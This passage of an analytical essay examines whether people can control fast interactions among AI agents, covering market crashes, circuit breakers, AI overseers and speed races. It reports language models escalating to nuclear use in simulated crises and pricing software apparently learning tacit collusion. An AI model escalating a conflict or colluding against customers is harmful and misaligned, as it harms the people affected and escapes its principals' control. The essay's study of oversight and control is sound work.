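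However, the time to undo an effect can also run out. Suppose a false report of a hurricane leads the agents of four hundred travellers to cancel their rooms at the same hotel within a minute. The travellers have no chance to stop the cancellations, but they have most of the afternoon to reverse them. An hour later, the manager can still reinstate every booking. By evening, she has let half of the rooms to other guests and could reinstate those bookings only by turning the new guests out.

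The travellers have that afternoon because the cancellations stop by themselves once every agent has acted. If an effect keeps doubling, being able to repair the damage later adds much less time. In the earlier example of a bank run that doubles every ten minutes, the customers had 56 minutes before the bank lost half its deposits and failed. If a rescue fund could revive the bank until it had lost 80%, they would gain only seven minutes.

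### Escalation between automated forces

Nobody can undo a missile strike. Some analysts worry about a *flash war*, in which automated forces react to each other and turn a minor incident into a serious conflict before either government can step in. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this worry and others about how AI could lead states to escalate without meaning to.

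The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes how two states' AI agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence might drive each other to escalate. The attacking agent may learn that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, and the defending agent may learn that striking back works better than waiting. Unless people oversee the agents and have a way to manage escalation, each agent's success gives the other a reason to go further.

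Both states might have individual control of their agents throughout. If a round of attack and response took 20 seconds, the agents would get through almost a thousand rounds in the five and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed to act on an alert. The two governments could repair some of the damage, such as by restoring deleted files from a backup, but neither could make the other forget a stolen secret or bring back a patient who died when a hospital lost power. Such irreversible harm might come early in the exchange.

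SIPRI's spiral is hypothetical. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in a wargame. It also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between adversaries, especially signals that they want to de-escalate. The outcome of a wargame depends on its rules and players, so this result shows how escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

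#### What language models do in a nuclear crisis

Language models have also played the part of national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises between nuclear-armed states, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, both sides at least made threatening moves with their nuclear forces. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model made even a minimal concession when it was losing, though some reduced the violence.

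To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's choices to it from lower but already extreme levels.

These games are evidence about how models choose when nobody supervises them. They were played in turns, not in real time, and had no human principal who might step in, so we can't tell from them whether people would have been too slow. Having more time also didn't reliably make the models escalate less. Claude typically went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike whether or not the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was much more sensitive to deadlines, reaching the tactical level in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios,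 so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. No model recommended using them in more than 1.9% of its answers. They also asked each model every question five times, with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

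It is hard to predict how two models would interact when each gives different advice on different occasions. It is also hard to know how much nuclear decisions will depend on these models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though Jensen and colleagues warn that AI may still shape the assessments and options those people receive.

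How much time a government has in a crisis also depends on its weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, meaning each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. A government that is confident its weapons would survive can wait to find out what has happened, but one that fears losing them may feel it has only minutes to act, however careful its AI systems are.

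### Petrol prices in Germany

In mid-2017, software that uses AI to set prices became widely available to German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to stations' *margins*, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price. They had prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018, because German stations must report each price change to a government unit in real time.

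The data didn't show which stations used the software. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for stations where at least two of three things changed abruptly within four weeks: how often the station changed prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017. These stations might have differed from the others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which a local manager doesn't decide.

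Adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In postcodes with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, which adds €1.60 to a 50-litre tank. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 5.5 cents. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise a later version of the study, which used different signs of adoption and classed about 20% of stations as adopters. In that version, margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all had adopted.

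When both stations in a postcode had adopted the software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to match its rival's price cut within five minutes. A station gains few customers from a price cut that its rival matches so quickly, and undercutting almost disappeared. Yet margins were not significantly higher until about a year after both had adopted the software.

Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, meaning that sellers keep prices high without an agreement. If the programs had been bad at competing, margins should have risen at once. But the researchers could not examine the programs, and they know of no direct evidence that any companies behaved anticompetitively.

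Documenting the effect took even longer. Margins began to rise around mid-2018 in places where both stations had adopted the software early. Assad and colleagues released the first version of their paper, which they describe as the first empirical analysis of the question, in 2020, about three years after the software had spread. The journal version followed in 2024.

Even once regulators knew about the effect, they had no easy way to correct it. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a company does not break competition law by deciding on its own to adopt pricing software, because the authorities look for communication between competitors. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, wanted more evidence before deciding whether to change the rules.

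Margins could still come down if stations changed their software or regulators restricted it. The drivers' accumulated losses are harder to reverse, because someone would have to work out who had bought fuel where. The station owners, who direct the pricing programs, have little reason to object to higher margins. The drivers who pay those margins have no control over the programs and depend on regulators to act for them.

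### Years to act and no way back

If AI gradually takes over the work that gives people their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people might have decades to respond but be unable to recover what they lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps one such path, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Chin notes that intervening at the start is difficult because people largely want capable AI.

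Annual statistics could reveal such a large change decades before it is complete. Suppose the share of national income that people earn by working falls by half a percentage point a year, and also varies at random by about one point from year to year. A statistician who fits a straight line to the annual figures can expect to distinguish the fall from chance after six readings. If the share falls half as fast, she needs ten. The share would take 40 years to fall by 20 points in the first case and 80 years in the second, so most of that time would remain in either case.

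With a good measure, people can detect a slow trend fairly soon. Real economic figures are harder to interpret because they move in cycles, and a fall in the wage share is only a rough sign of how much influence people have lost. People would also have to agree on how to respond. Those who own the AI systems might be content with the trend, and each country might want the others to slow down first.

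Regaining influence also gets harder as people wait, because they need influence to do it. A strike is a weaker threat when machines already do half of the work. Suppose the loss becomes permanent in 30 years, and reversing it would take ten years if people started to organise today. If every year of waiting added six months to the task, they would have to start within about 13 years, rather than the 20 they would have if the task didn't grow.

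Those figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. It is also uncertain how far people could recover from such a loss. People have overthrown entrenched governments before, though usually ones that still needed soldiers and workers.

### Moving the limit

Because of these cases, the timescale condition should be changed so that available time ends when repair becomes impossible or more burdensome than the principals would accept. For the hotel bookings, that happens when the manager rents the rooms out again. In the cyber conflict, it happens at the first serious harm that no government can reverse.

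A rise in petrol margins has no such moment, because drivers lose a little more each day. People would have to decide how much total loss they would accept. If two stations sell 300,000 litres a month between them, a rise of 3.2 cents a litre costs their customers €9,600 a month. A limit of €100,000 would give regulators just over ten months to act from the time the rise took full effect.

Whether an effect is too hard to undo is partly a matter of judgement, and people affected by the same event may judge differently. After the 2010 crash, cancelling trades returned shares to investors who had sold for a penny but not to those who had sold at half price. The crash was therefore reversible for some investors but not others, and their available time differed.

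With the limit moved, meeting the condition is necessary if people can prevent irreparable harm only by responding, but it is still not sufficient. A slow effect can also fail the condition if people take even longer to detect it or agree on a response, for example if they have twenty years but need thirty.

### A test for being outpaced

This makes the condition easy to fail, perhaps too easy. If people never agree to act, their response time is infinite, and they fail the condition however slowly the problem develops. "Outpaced" would then describe any problem that the people responsible for it have left unsolved, such as potholes or poverty.

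To avoid this, one can generalise the earlier thought experiment of a market that trades only once a week, and ask whether the same principals, with the same information and incentives, would have corrected the effect if it had unfolded more slowly. If they would have, the effect outpaced them, but if no amount of slowing would have helped, the problem has a cause other than speed.

The answer can also include how much slower the effect would have had to be for people to act in time. In the simulated market with 400 trading agents, investors had at most eight minutes after the false headline. At the pace assumed earlier, they would have needed 42 minutes to stop three-quarters of their agents, so a crash about five times slower would have given them enough time. The bottle manufacturers had five months and needed seven, so the glut would have had to grow only 1.4 times more slowly.

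In the German petrol case, the regulators' problem was probably legal and had little to do with speed. If margins had taken ten years to rise instead of one, the law would still have permitted the software and the station owners would still have profited from it.

Whether more time would help prevent military escalation depends on who is deciding. Two governments that both wanted to avoid a war could use an extra day to contact each other and order their forces to stop. Payne's models had up to 40 turns in the open-ended games and still conceded nothing, so giving them longer might not have helped. In gradual disempowerment, people would be outpaced if they needed fifteen years to agree on a remedy but had only ten. If every country always gained by automating faster than its neighbours, and none could trust the others to stop, even another century might not help.

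Nobody can rerun events at a different speed, so the answer is usually a judgement. Slowing an effect may also change the incentives that the test holds fixed. Drivers who would protest about a sudden rise of three cents may barely notice a rise of a tenth of a cent a month. A change that takes centuries also gives people time to replace their laws and institutions, after which they are hardly the same principals. The test is therefore most informative when a modest change of pace would clearly have changed the outcome.

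### Built over years, over in minutes

A system that fails in minutes may have taken years to build. Chin makes this point about the 2010 crash, which followed a years-long shift to automated high-frequency trading. Regulators, exchanges and trading firms therefore had years to ask what would happen if many buyers' programs stopped at once.

The timescale condition therefore applies to both the event and the structure that makes it possible. In the simulated market, going from 100 to 200 DeepSeek agents made a crash likely after the false headline. If the number of agents in a real market grew by 5% a month, it would double in about 14 months. People would have more than a year to respond to the growing danger, but investors would have minutes to respond once the headline appeared.

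The growing danger may be hard to see, because prices can look normal until the headline arrives. Detecting it earlier would require testing how the agents behave together. SIPRI points out that no existing framework requires or enables AI companies to run such tests with each other's agents, and that most safety evaluations still take place inside individual companies. It also warns that the time for changing the structure may run out, since adding safeguards to a widely used technology is often costly and cumbersome. A structure that is easy to change at first can be nearly irreversible by the time the first crash reveals the problem.

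Even if people see the danger in time, they may have reasons not to change the structure. A trading firm that slows down loses business to faster firms, so ten more years might not have changed how the market worked in 2010. The slowing test can therefore give different results for the crash and the years before it.

In 2013, the German government introduced real-time reporting of petrol prices because it was worried about tacit collusion and high prices, and wanted drivers to be able to find the cheapest station. Clark and Ershov explain that the same data also let pricing software learn from past prices and monitor every competitor. The software arrived about four years after the rule, so the government had time to consider how machines might use the data.

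## Whether rules set in advance can replace a timely human response

According to premise 3, principals control an unforeseen effect only if they can correct it after they observe it. But people control many fast events without observing them. When lightning strikes a power line, a relay detects the surge and a breaker disconnects the line, typically within about a tenth of a second. The engineers who chose the relay's settings may be asleep or retired. The grid company still controls its line, because the equipment did what the company had decided years earlier it should do in such a case.

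The most serious objection to the argument is that rules set in advance can replace a timely human response. Chin and colleagues define being in control as reliably achieving the goals one has set, which doesn't require anyone to react in person. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees while its owner is out. The engineers didn't have to foresee the lightning, because they only had to know that too much current is harmful, whether the cause is a storm or a fallen tree.

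The order freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulated market stopped a fall that no person had observed, so Premise 3 is false as stated. It is still unsettled how much of the premise holds once rules like this count as a form of control.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of AI agents a scientific topic or a whole field, access to the literature, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced so much that the researchers expect to need months to review it all. They think people will fall further behind, but argue that "keeping up and staying in control are different things". Their example is chess, where the best programs play far beyond human understanding but people still choose how to use them.

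They think control can rest on people who set the agents' goals and can stop them, automated checks with a known error rate, and enough experts to audit a sample of the results. They also want institutions to decide in advance how to respond when agents reach a given level. For example, once audits show that agents review a kind of result as reliably as experts do, a field could accept such results without a person reading each one.

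This works better for research than for markets. A mathematical proof does little until someone relies on it, and Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that an engineer can decline to use a result nobody understands. The four hundred investors can't wait in this way, because each sale moves the price immediately. The two researchers also warn that people notice mistakes by understanding a field, and admit they don't know how to build safeguards that hold.

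### What a rule can provide for

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* limits what any fixed set of responses can achieve. Suppose twelve different things can go wrong in a greenhouse, and its control system has three possible responses. If no response has the same result for two different problems, the twelve problems must lead to at least four different results. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

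If the grower will accept only one outcome, the system needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Someone also has to match each response to its disturbance beforehand, so a problem nobody foresaw gets no response or the wrong one. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, call this the "rule blind zone", where the system has to rely on people's flexible judgement. That judgement comes too late when an effect develops faster than people can respond.

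Very general rules are a partial exception to the law, because a single response can have the same result for many problems. A fuse box cuts the power whether a mouse or a leaking pipe caused the short circuit, and would do so even if no electrician had ever heard of the cause. This is enough if the owner only wants to keep the house from burning down, but it also switches off the freezer. A general rule covers more disturbances by giving up other things people wanted from the system.

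A rule set in advance depends on assumptions made by the people who wrote it. It has to measure something that changes whenever there is trouble. It also has to cover everything that contributes to the trouble, including the number of agents. If only each agent's sales are capped, at 300 shares, then 400 agents can sell 120,000 shares and 800 agents can sell 240,000. Finally, the rule needs a safe state to return to. Stopping is a safe response for a lift between floors, for example, but not for an aeroplane in flight.

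Unlike the current in a fuse box, groups of delegates can anticipate a cutoff and change their behavior before it happens. Investors who know that trading is about to stop may hurry to sell first, and their agents may do the same. Automatic trading halts are therefore a good test of the objection, because they apply the simplest general rule, "stop", to thousands of participants who know what will trigger it.

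### The American halts of March 2020

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, and have since changed the thresholds three times. The table draws on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA compiled with advisers from large investment and trading firms.

| Year | Falls that stopped trading | What happened next |
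|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19% | The Dow roughly tripled, so the same number of points became a much smaller percentage. |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then equal to 5.4% and 8.5% | On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 7.2% closed the market early. |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and trading continued. |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 index | The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020. |

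The 1998 rule had a second gap, because it allowed no halt for a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. The program that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010 started at 2:32. Each version of the rule covered the previous surprise but not the next one, and people then took months or years to agree on a correction.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the present rule worked as intended. The S&P 500 was down 7% within six minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, and within about a second on 16 March. On 18 March, it reached the 7% threshold just before 1 p.m. Each time, trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped for 15 minutes.

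CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, still stopped its market manually. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and, even though they were expecting it, stopped trading about a minute after the software did. According to the MWCB Working Group, some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

It is harder to tell whether the halts did any good. The MWCB Working Group concludes that they appear to have calmed the market without causing harm, though its members were assessing their own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that people also traded more and bought more of the worst-hit shares. It finds that the halts helped overall. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told MIT Sloan that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as prices approached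 the threshold, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

March 2020 is therefore strong evidence that a simple rule can stop a very large group of people and machines almost at once, but much weaker evidence that the rule averted a disaster. The halts also left investors, including any who were away when trading stopped, to decide what to do next. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that halts are usually justified as giving brokers time to contact their clients and get new instructions.

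### The morning of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices plunged at the opening, but the market-wide trading halt did not take effect. By 9:35, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was 7.8% below Friday's close. But the halt depends on the official index, which fell by only 5.2%.

The SEC staff's summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains the difference. The index generally used the latest price from each share's main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opened its shares partly by hand on turbulent days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. For the others, the index was still using Friday's prices. The software followed the rule correctly, but it used the wrong number for the first twelve minutes of trading.

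A separate rule, which regulators introduced after the 2010 crash, pauses trading in a single share or fund for at least five minutes. It paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper. That morning, many shares in the baskets had not started trading, so firms could not tell what the funds were worth.

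Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading pauses were more common in funds with a bigger surge in trading or a bigger drop in offers to buy and sell. Funds whose prices normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than those that followed it least closely.

Some funds resumed trading only to pause again. One industry witness, quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, thought a five-minute pause was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports another explanation from Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage firm Convergex. He said market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the auctions that restart trading, which kept the cycle going.

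Each pause followed a rule that made sense for one fund, but hundreds of pauses together may have made all the funds harder to value. If so, the standing instructions had a combined effect of their own. The damage was limited, since about 80% of exchange-traded products never paused, and the fund that had fallen 7.8% was back above its opening price by 9:40. People took much longer to understand the episode. The SEC's staff published their account on 29 December, according to the National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016).

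### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide trading halt at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that on 4 January trading stopped at 1:12 p.m., resumed 15 minutes later, and ended for the day at 1:33, and that on 7 January it stopped at about 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. DW reported that when trading resumed on 7 January, the index took only one minute to reach the 7% threshold.

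Late that evening, China's securities regulator suspended the rule. A spokesman said the rule had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts told Fortune the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

A nearby threshold may speed up selling. Suppose an investor is content to keep her shares as long as she can sell them later in the day. If the index is down 6.5% and the market will close at 7%, she may be unable to sell until tomorrow, whatever happens overnight. She has a reason to sell now, and her sale brings the threshold closer for everyone else. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The same kind of feedback drives bank runs, but here investors fear the market closure, which is meant to be a safeguard.

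Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with a trading halt to an otherwise identical one without. The possibility of a halt made investors less willing to hold shares, and prices became more volatile as they neared the threshold. In E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020, they found that volatility and trading rose and sharp falls became more likely as the market approached a threshold. This fits the model, but a market close to a 7% fall is already in trouble, so the data alone can't show how much of the pattern came from the possibility of a halt.

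There is also evidence against this. The MWCB Working Group notes that in March 2020 the index fell further after each of the four halts at 7% but never reached 13%, which suggests that neither threshold determined where prices settled. However, this doesn't show whether people sold faster as the index neared a 7% fall. The research arm of WFE, the exchanges' trade association, tested that more directly and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

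Researchers also disagree about China. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment, but other research on the same days found no magnet effect. The effect probably depends on how the halts are designed. After a first halt in China, the index had only two percentage points left to fall before the market closed for the day, whereas the US index has six points left before a second pause of 15 minutes.

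China's regulator could have learned this from the American halts of 1997. Those thresholds were also low and close together, and the second one also ended trading for the day. When trading resumed after the first halt, the Dow fell to the second threshold in 24 minutes. The MWCB Working Group recalls that people at the time suspected this design had added to the selling. A rule can therefore fail in a way its designers didn't plan for, even when others have already seen that kind of failure.

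Better designs may weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that a halt does less harm before it is triggered if it depends on price volatility instead of how far prices have fallen. Chen also wants regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working. These signs are harder to define in advance than a percentage fall, so relying on them would bring back some of the human judgement that the rule was meant to replace.

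### Limits that each firm must set

The law also requires trading firms to limit their own systems. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which dates from 2010, a broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, and paid $12 million.

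The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. They must also have a *kill function*, which lets them cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

These duties strengthen each firm's control over its own trading. Knight would have lost far less if its system had stopped at a preset limit. But a firm's limits apply only to its own orders, and four hundred firms can crash the price together while each stays within its limits. A kill function can also make a crash worse when many firms use it at once. On 6 May 2010, firms that stopped trading as a precaution left other people's sell orders with almost no buyers.

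The power grid, which the objection uses as a model, has had this problem too. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz to 50.2. This was reasonable when there were few of them, but by about 2011 there were so many that if they had all switched off at once, Europe's grid could have lost more power than it kept in immediate reserve. In 2012 the German government ordered the owners of several hundred thousand installations to have them adjusted so that they would no longer all switch off together.

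This supports the objection in one respect, because engineers identified the danger by calculation and removed it before it caused a blackout. But they could do so because the installations followed a published rule, someone was responsible for the whole grid, and the government could make every owner comply. Nobody has a similar overview of all the purchasing agents in a country, or similar authority over them.

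### AI overseers

If fixed rules are too rigid and people are too slow, AI systems could watch the agents and step in. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that either halts an agent or alerts a person, especially when an action is risky or hard to undo. A commentary on Mondaq argues that people can no longer follow the most complex agents as they work, so a machine has to watch them while people supervise at a higher level.

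An overseer of this kind could make the objection much stronger. Its principals could tell it to stop the agents whenever something happens that most principals would object to, and leave it to recognise such cases. They would not have to list every disturbance, or even choose a quantity to measure. Even if the overseer did this perfectly, its principals would still have to settle whose instructions it follows.

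#### An overseer for each principal

Suppose each of the four hundred investors has her own overseer, which watches her trading agent and obeys only her. When her agent tries to sell a thousand shares because the price has dropped, as she asked, the overseer allows the sale because nothing is wrong with it. The other 399 overseers do the same, so the situation is no different from before they were added.

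The overseers might do better if they also watched the whole market, but they would then all react to the same price at the same moment. If stopping fifty agents from selling would be enough, and all four hundred overseers stopped theirs, the correction would be eight times as strong as needed. If the overseers also stopped agents that were buying, they could make the fall worse. An overseer loyal to one investor may even have a reason to let that investor's agent sell before the others do.

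An overseer that acts for a principal is another delegate, so the argument about delegates' joint effects applies to overseers too. Adding a second overseer to watch each first one doesn't help, because it too would answer to a single investor. The investors could tell their overseers to share information and act on a common plan. That might work well, but the investors would then have to agree on the plan, and their separate overseers would amount to one shared overseer.

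Checking each agent's work more carefully does not solve this problem. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all decisions are mistaken. But a problem that arises only from many decisions combined, such as ten thousand websites sharing one calendar component, might not show up in any of the 300.

#### One overseer for everybody

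A shared overseer could see every order and stop all four hundred agents with one command. This solves the problems of information and delay. It also gives whoever directs the overseer power over every investor's agent, so the investors have to decide who directs it.

Investors might let the exchange direct the overseer, elect a committee to do it, or leave it to the company that built the overseer. Their interests differ, since an investor who has bet on a fall in prices doesn't want the overseer to prevent one. Gusev and Bernal Neira make a related argument that if people let agents choose what research to work on, the agents and the few organisations that run them will set its direction, although nobody decided that they should.

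A shared overseer can also make a mistake that affects everyone. If it mistakes an ordinary fall for a crash, it stops the whole market. Separate overseers might not avoid this, because they may all run on the same model. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that models trained on similar data share their errors, so only someone who understands the subject independently can notice them.

Investors can appoint a shared overseer and still keep control. Shareholders control companies through boards of directors, though most take no part in daily decisions. The chain of overseers can end with a committee of people that meets once a month, as long as the committee can see what the overseer has done and change the overseer's instructions.

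The timescale condition then applies to the committee, which has to notice a bad result and change the overseer's instructions in time. A monthly meeting may be soon enough if the overseer is slightly too cautious and costs investors a little each day, but it is far too late if the overseer misunderstands a new kind of event and sells everybody's shares in an afternoon. The overseer could have standing instructions to do nothing irreversible without approval, but that is again a rule set in advance, and it works only if waiting is safe.

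### Keeping to a limit and choosing a direction

Premise 3 needs to be weaker. Principals control an unforeseen effect only if either a rule they set in advance keeps it within limits they accept or they can correct it after observing it. The rule can be a fixed threshold or an instruction to a shared overseer. The argument's conclusion then becomes narrower too, because principals who respond slowly can still jointly control many fast effects.

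People can use rules to keep a joint outcome within a limit when they agree on the limit in advance, can measure the outcome reliably, and have a rule that covers enough of the agents. They also need to have checked how people and agents will behave as the limit approaches. The trading halts of March 2020 met most of these requirements. The halt that failed to take effect in 2015 lacked a reliable measurement, and China's halt may have failed because of how investors behaved near its thresholds.

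Limits set in advance help much less when people have to make a new decision. Suppose the AI purchasing agents of a hundred hospitals all rush to order the same drug after a false report of a shortage. A rule that no hospital may buy more than a week's supply would stop the rush, whatever caused it. But suppose the report is true, and there is only enough of the drug for half of the patients. The rule still prevents hoarding, but it doesn't determine who should be treated first. If the hospitals need five days to agree on that and the drug runs out in three, they will be too late to decide who gets it, even though they all kept to the limit.

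The hospitals could have agreed on an order of priority beforehand, as some do for pandemics. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend similar commitments, in which institutions decide now what they will do if agents reach a particular level of ability. Such plans let people specify in advance what agents should do as well as what they must not do, but only in situations somebody has imagined. An AI overseer could decide what to do in a situation nobody had imagined, and it might decide well, but the decision would still be the overseer's unless the people who direct it had time to reverse it.

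How much this matters depends on how long people can wait in the safe state. A rule that stops the agents gives people time to choose only for as long as they can do without the agents' work. US stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most investors could wait. China's regulator needed four days of trading to decide that its halt was a mistake, and it could then suspend the rule. A hospital can't stop treating patients for four days while its managers negotiate.

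## Whether the interaction can be slowed down

The hundred hospitals needed five days to agree on who should get the scarce drug, but it ran out in three. If their agents had bought it slowly enough to make it last six days, the hospitals could have decided in time. Principals can therefore also meet the timescale condition by slowing the interaction to give themselves more time. Unlike setting rules in advance, this doesn't require anyone to foresee what will go wrong, as long as it goes wrong slowly enough for people to deal with it.

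The difficulty is that being faster than everyone else usually pays.

### Why nobody slows down alone

Suppose two trading firms compete for £10 million of profit a year. If they are equally fast, they split it. If one is faster, it takes £9 million and leaves £1 million for the other. A fast system costs £2 million a year to run. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of pounds.

| | Firm B is slow | Firm B is fast |
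|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is slow** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| **Firm A is fast** | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Firm A earns more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both buy fast systems and earn £3 million each, although they would have earned £5 million each if both had stayed slow. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

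A fine of more than £2 million a year for being fast would make staying slow the better choice in every case. Firms that expect to compete for many years may not need a fine. If each stays slow only as long as the other does, a firm that speeds up gains £2 million in the first year and loses £2 million in every later year. That should deter any firm that cares at least half as much about next year's profit as about this year's. But each firm must be able to see how fast the other is, and this arrangement is much harder to maintain among several hundred firms than between two.

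The table leaves out everyone except the two firms. If fast trading makes crashes more likely, investors bear some of the cost, and neither firm has to take that into account. A firm has more reason to slow down alone when the risk falls mostly on itself, as it did for Knight Capital.

### A race measured in millionths of a second

Real trading firms have competed on speed for years. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the fact that exchanges process orders continuously and one at a time. When many firms learn the same news at the same moment, the firm whose order arrives first makes the profit.

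One such profit comes from brief price differences between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. In 2010, a company completed a $300 million cable between the two cities that saved traders about three milliseconds on the round trip. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises Budish and colleagues' finding that, as firms became much faster, the typical price difference went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from catching one stayed about the same.

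Counting these races requires data on the losers, but ordinary market data include only the orders that succeed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by only 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the firm whose message arrived slightly later won because the exchange's computers processed the messages in the wrong order.

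The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of all trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about 50p on every £10,000 traded. Extrapolating from one exchange in one year, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake worldwide. These figures show that firms will compete very hard for an advantage that no person could perceive, but not that races cause crashes.

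### Auctions at fixed intervals

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them together at a single price.

Suppose a firm is offering to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 when news arrives that makes each share worth £10.11. The seller tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy. On a continuous exchange, if all ten are equally fast, one of the other firms gets the shares nine times out of ten and makes £100. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay for a slightly faster system. The seller also has a reason to ask for more next time to cover such losses, so ordinary investors pay more.

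If the exchange holds an auction every tenth of a second, the seller's cancellation counts as long as it arrives before the interval ends. A seller who is ten microseconds slower than the buyers misses the deadline only if the news arrives in the last ten microseconds or so of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. Even then, the seller loses little, because all nine buyers bid in the same auction and push the price up to about £10.11.

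This changes the payoff table, because a slightly faster firm no longer takes a bigger share of the profit but still pays £2 million a year for its fast system. Each firm therefore does best by staying slow, even if there is no fine and it doesn't trust its rival.

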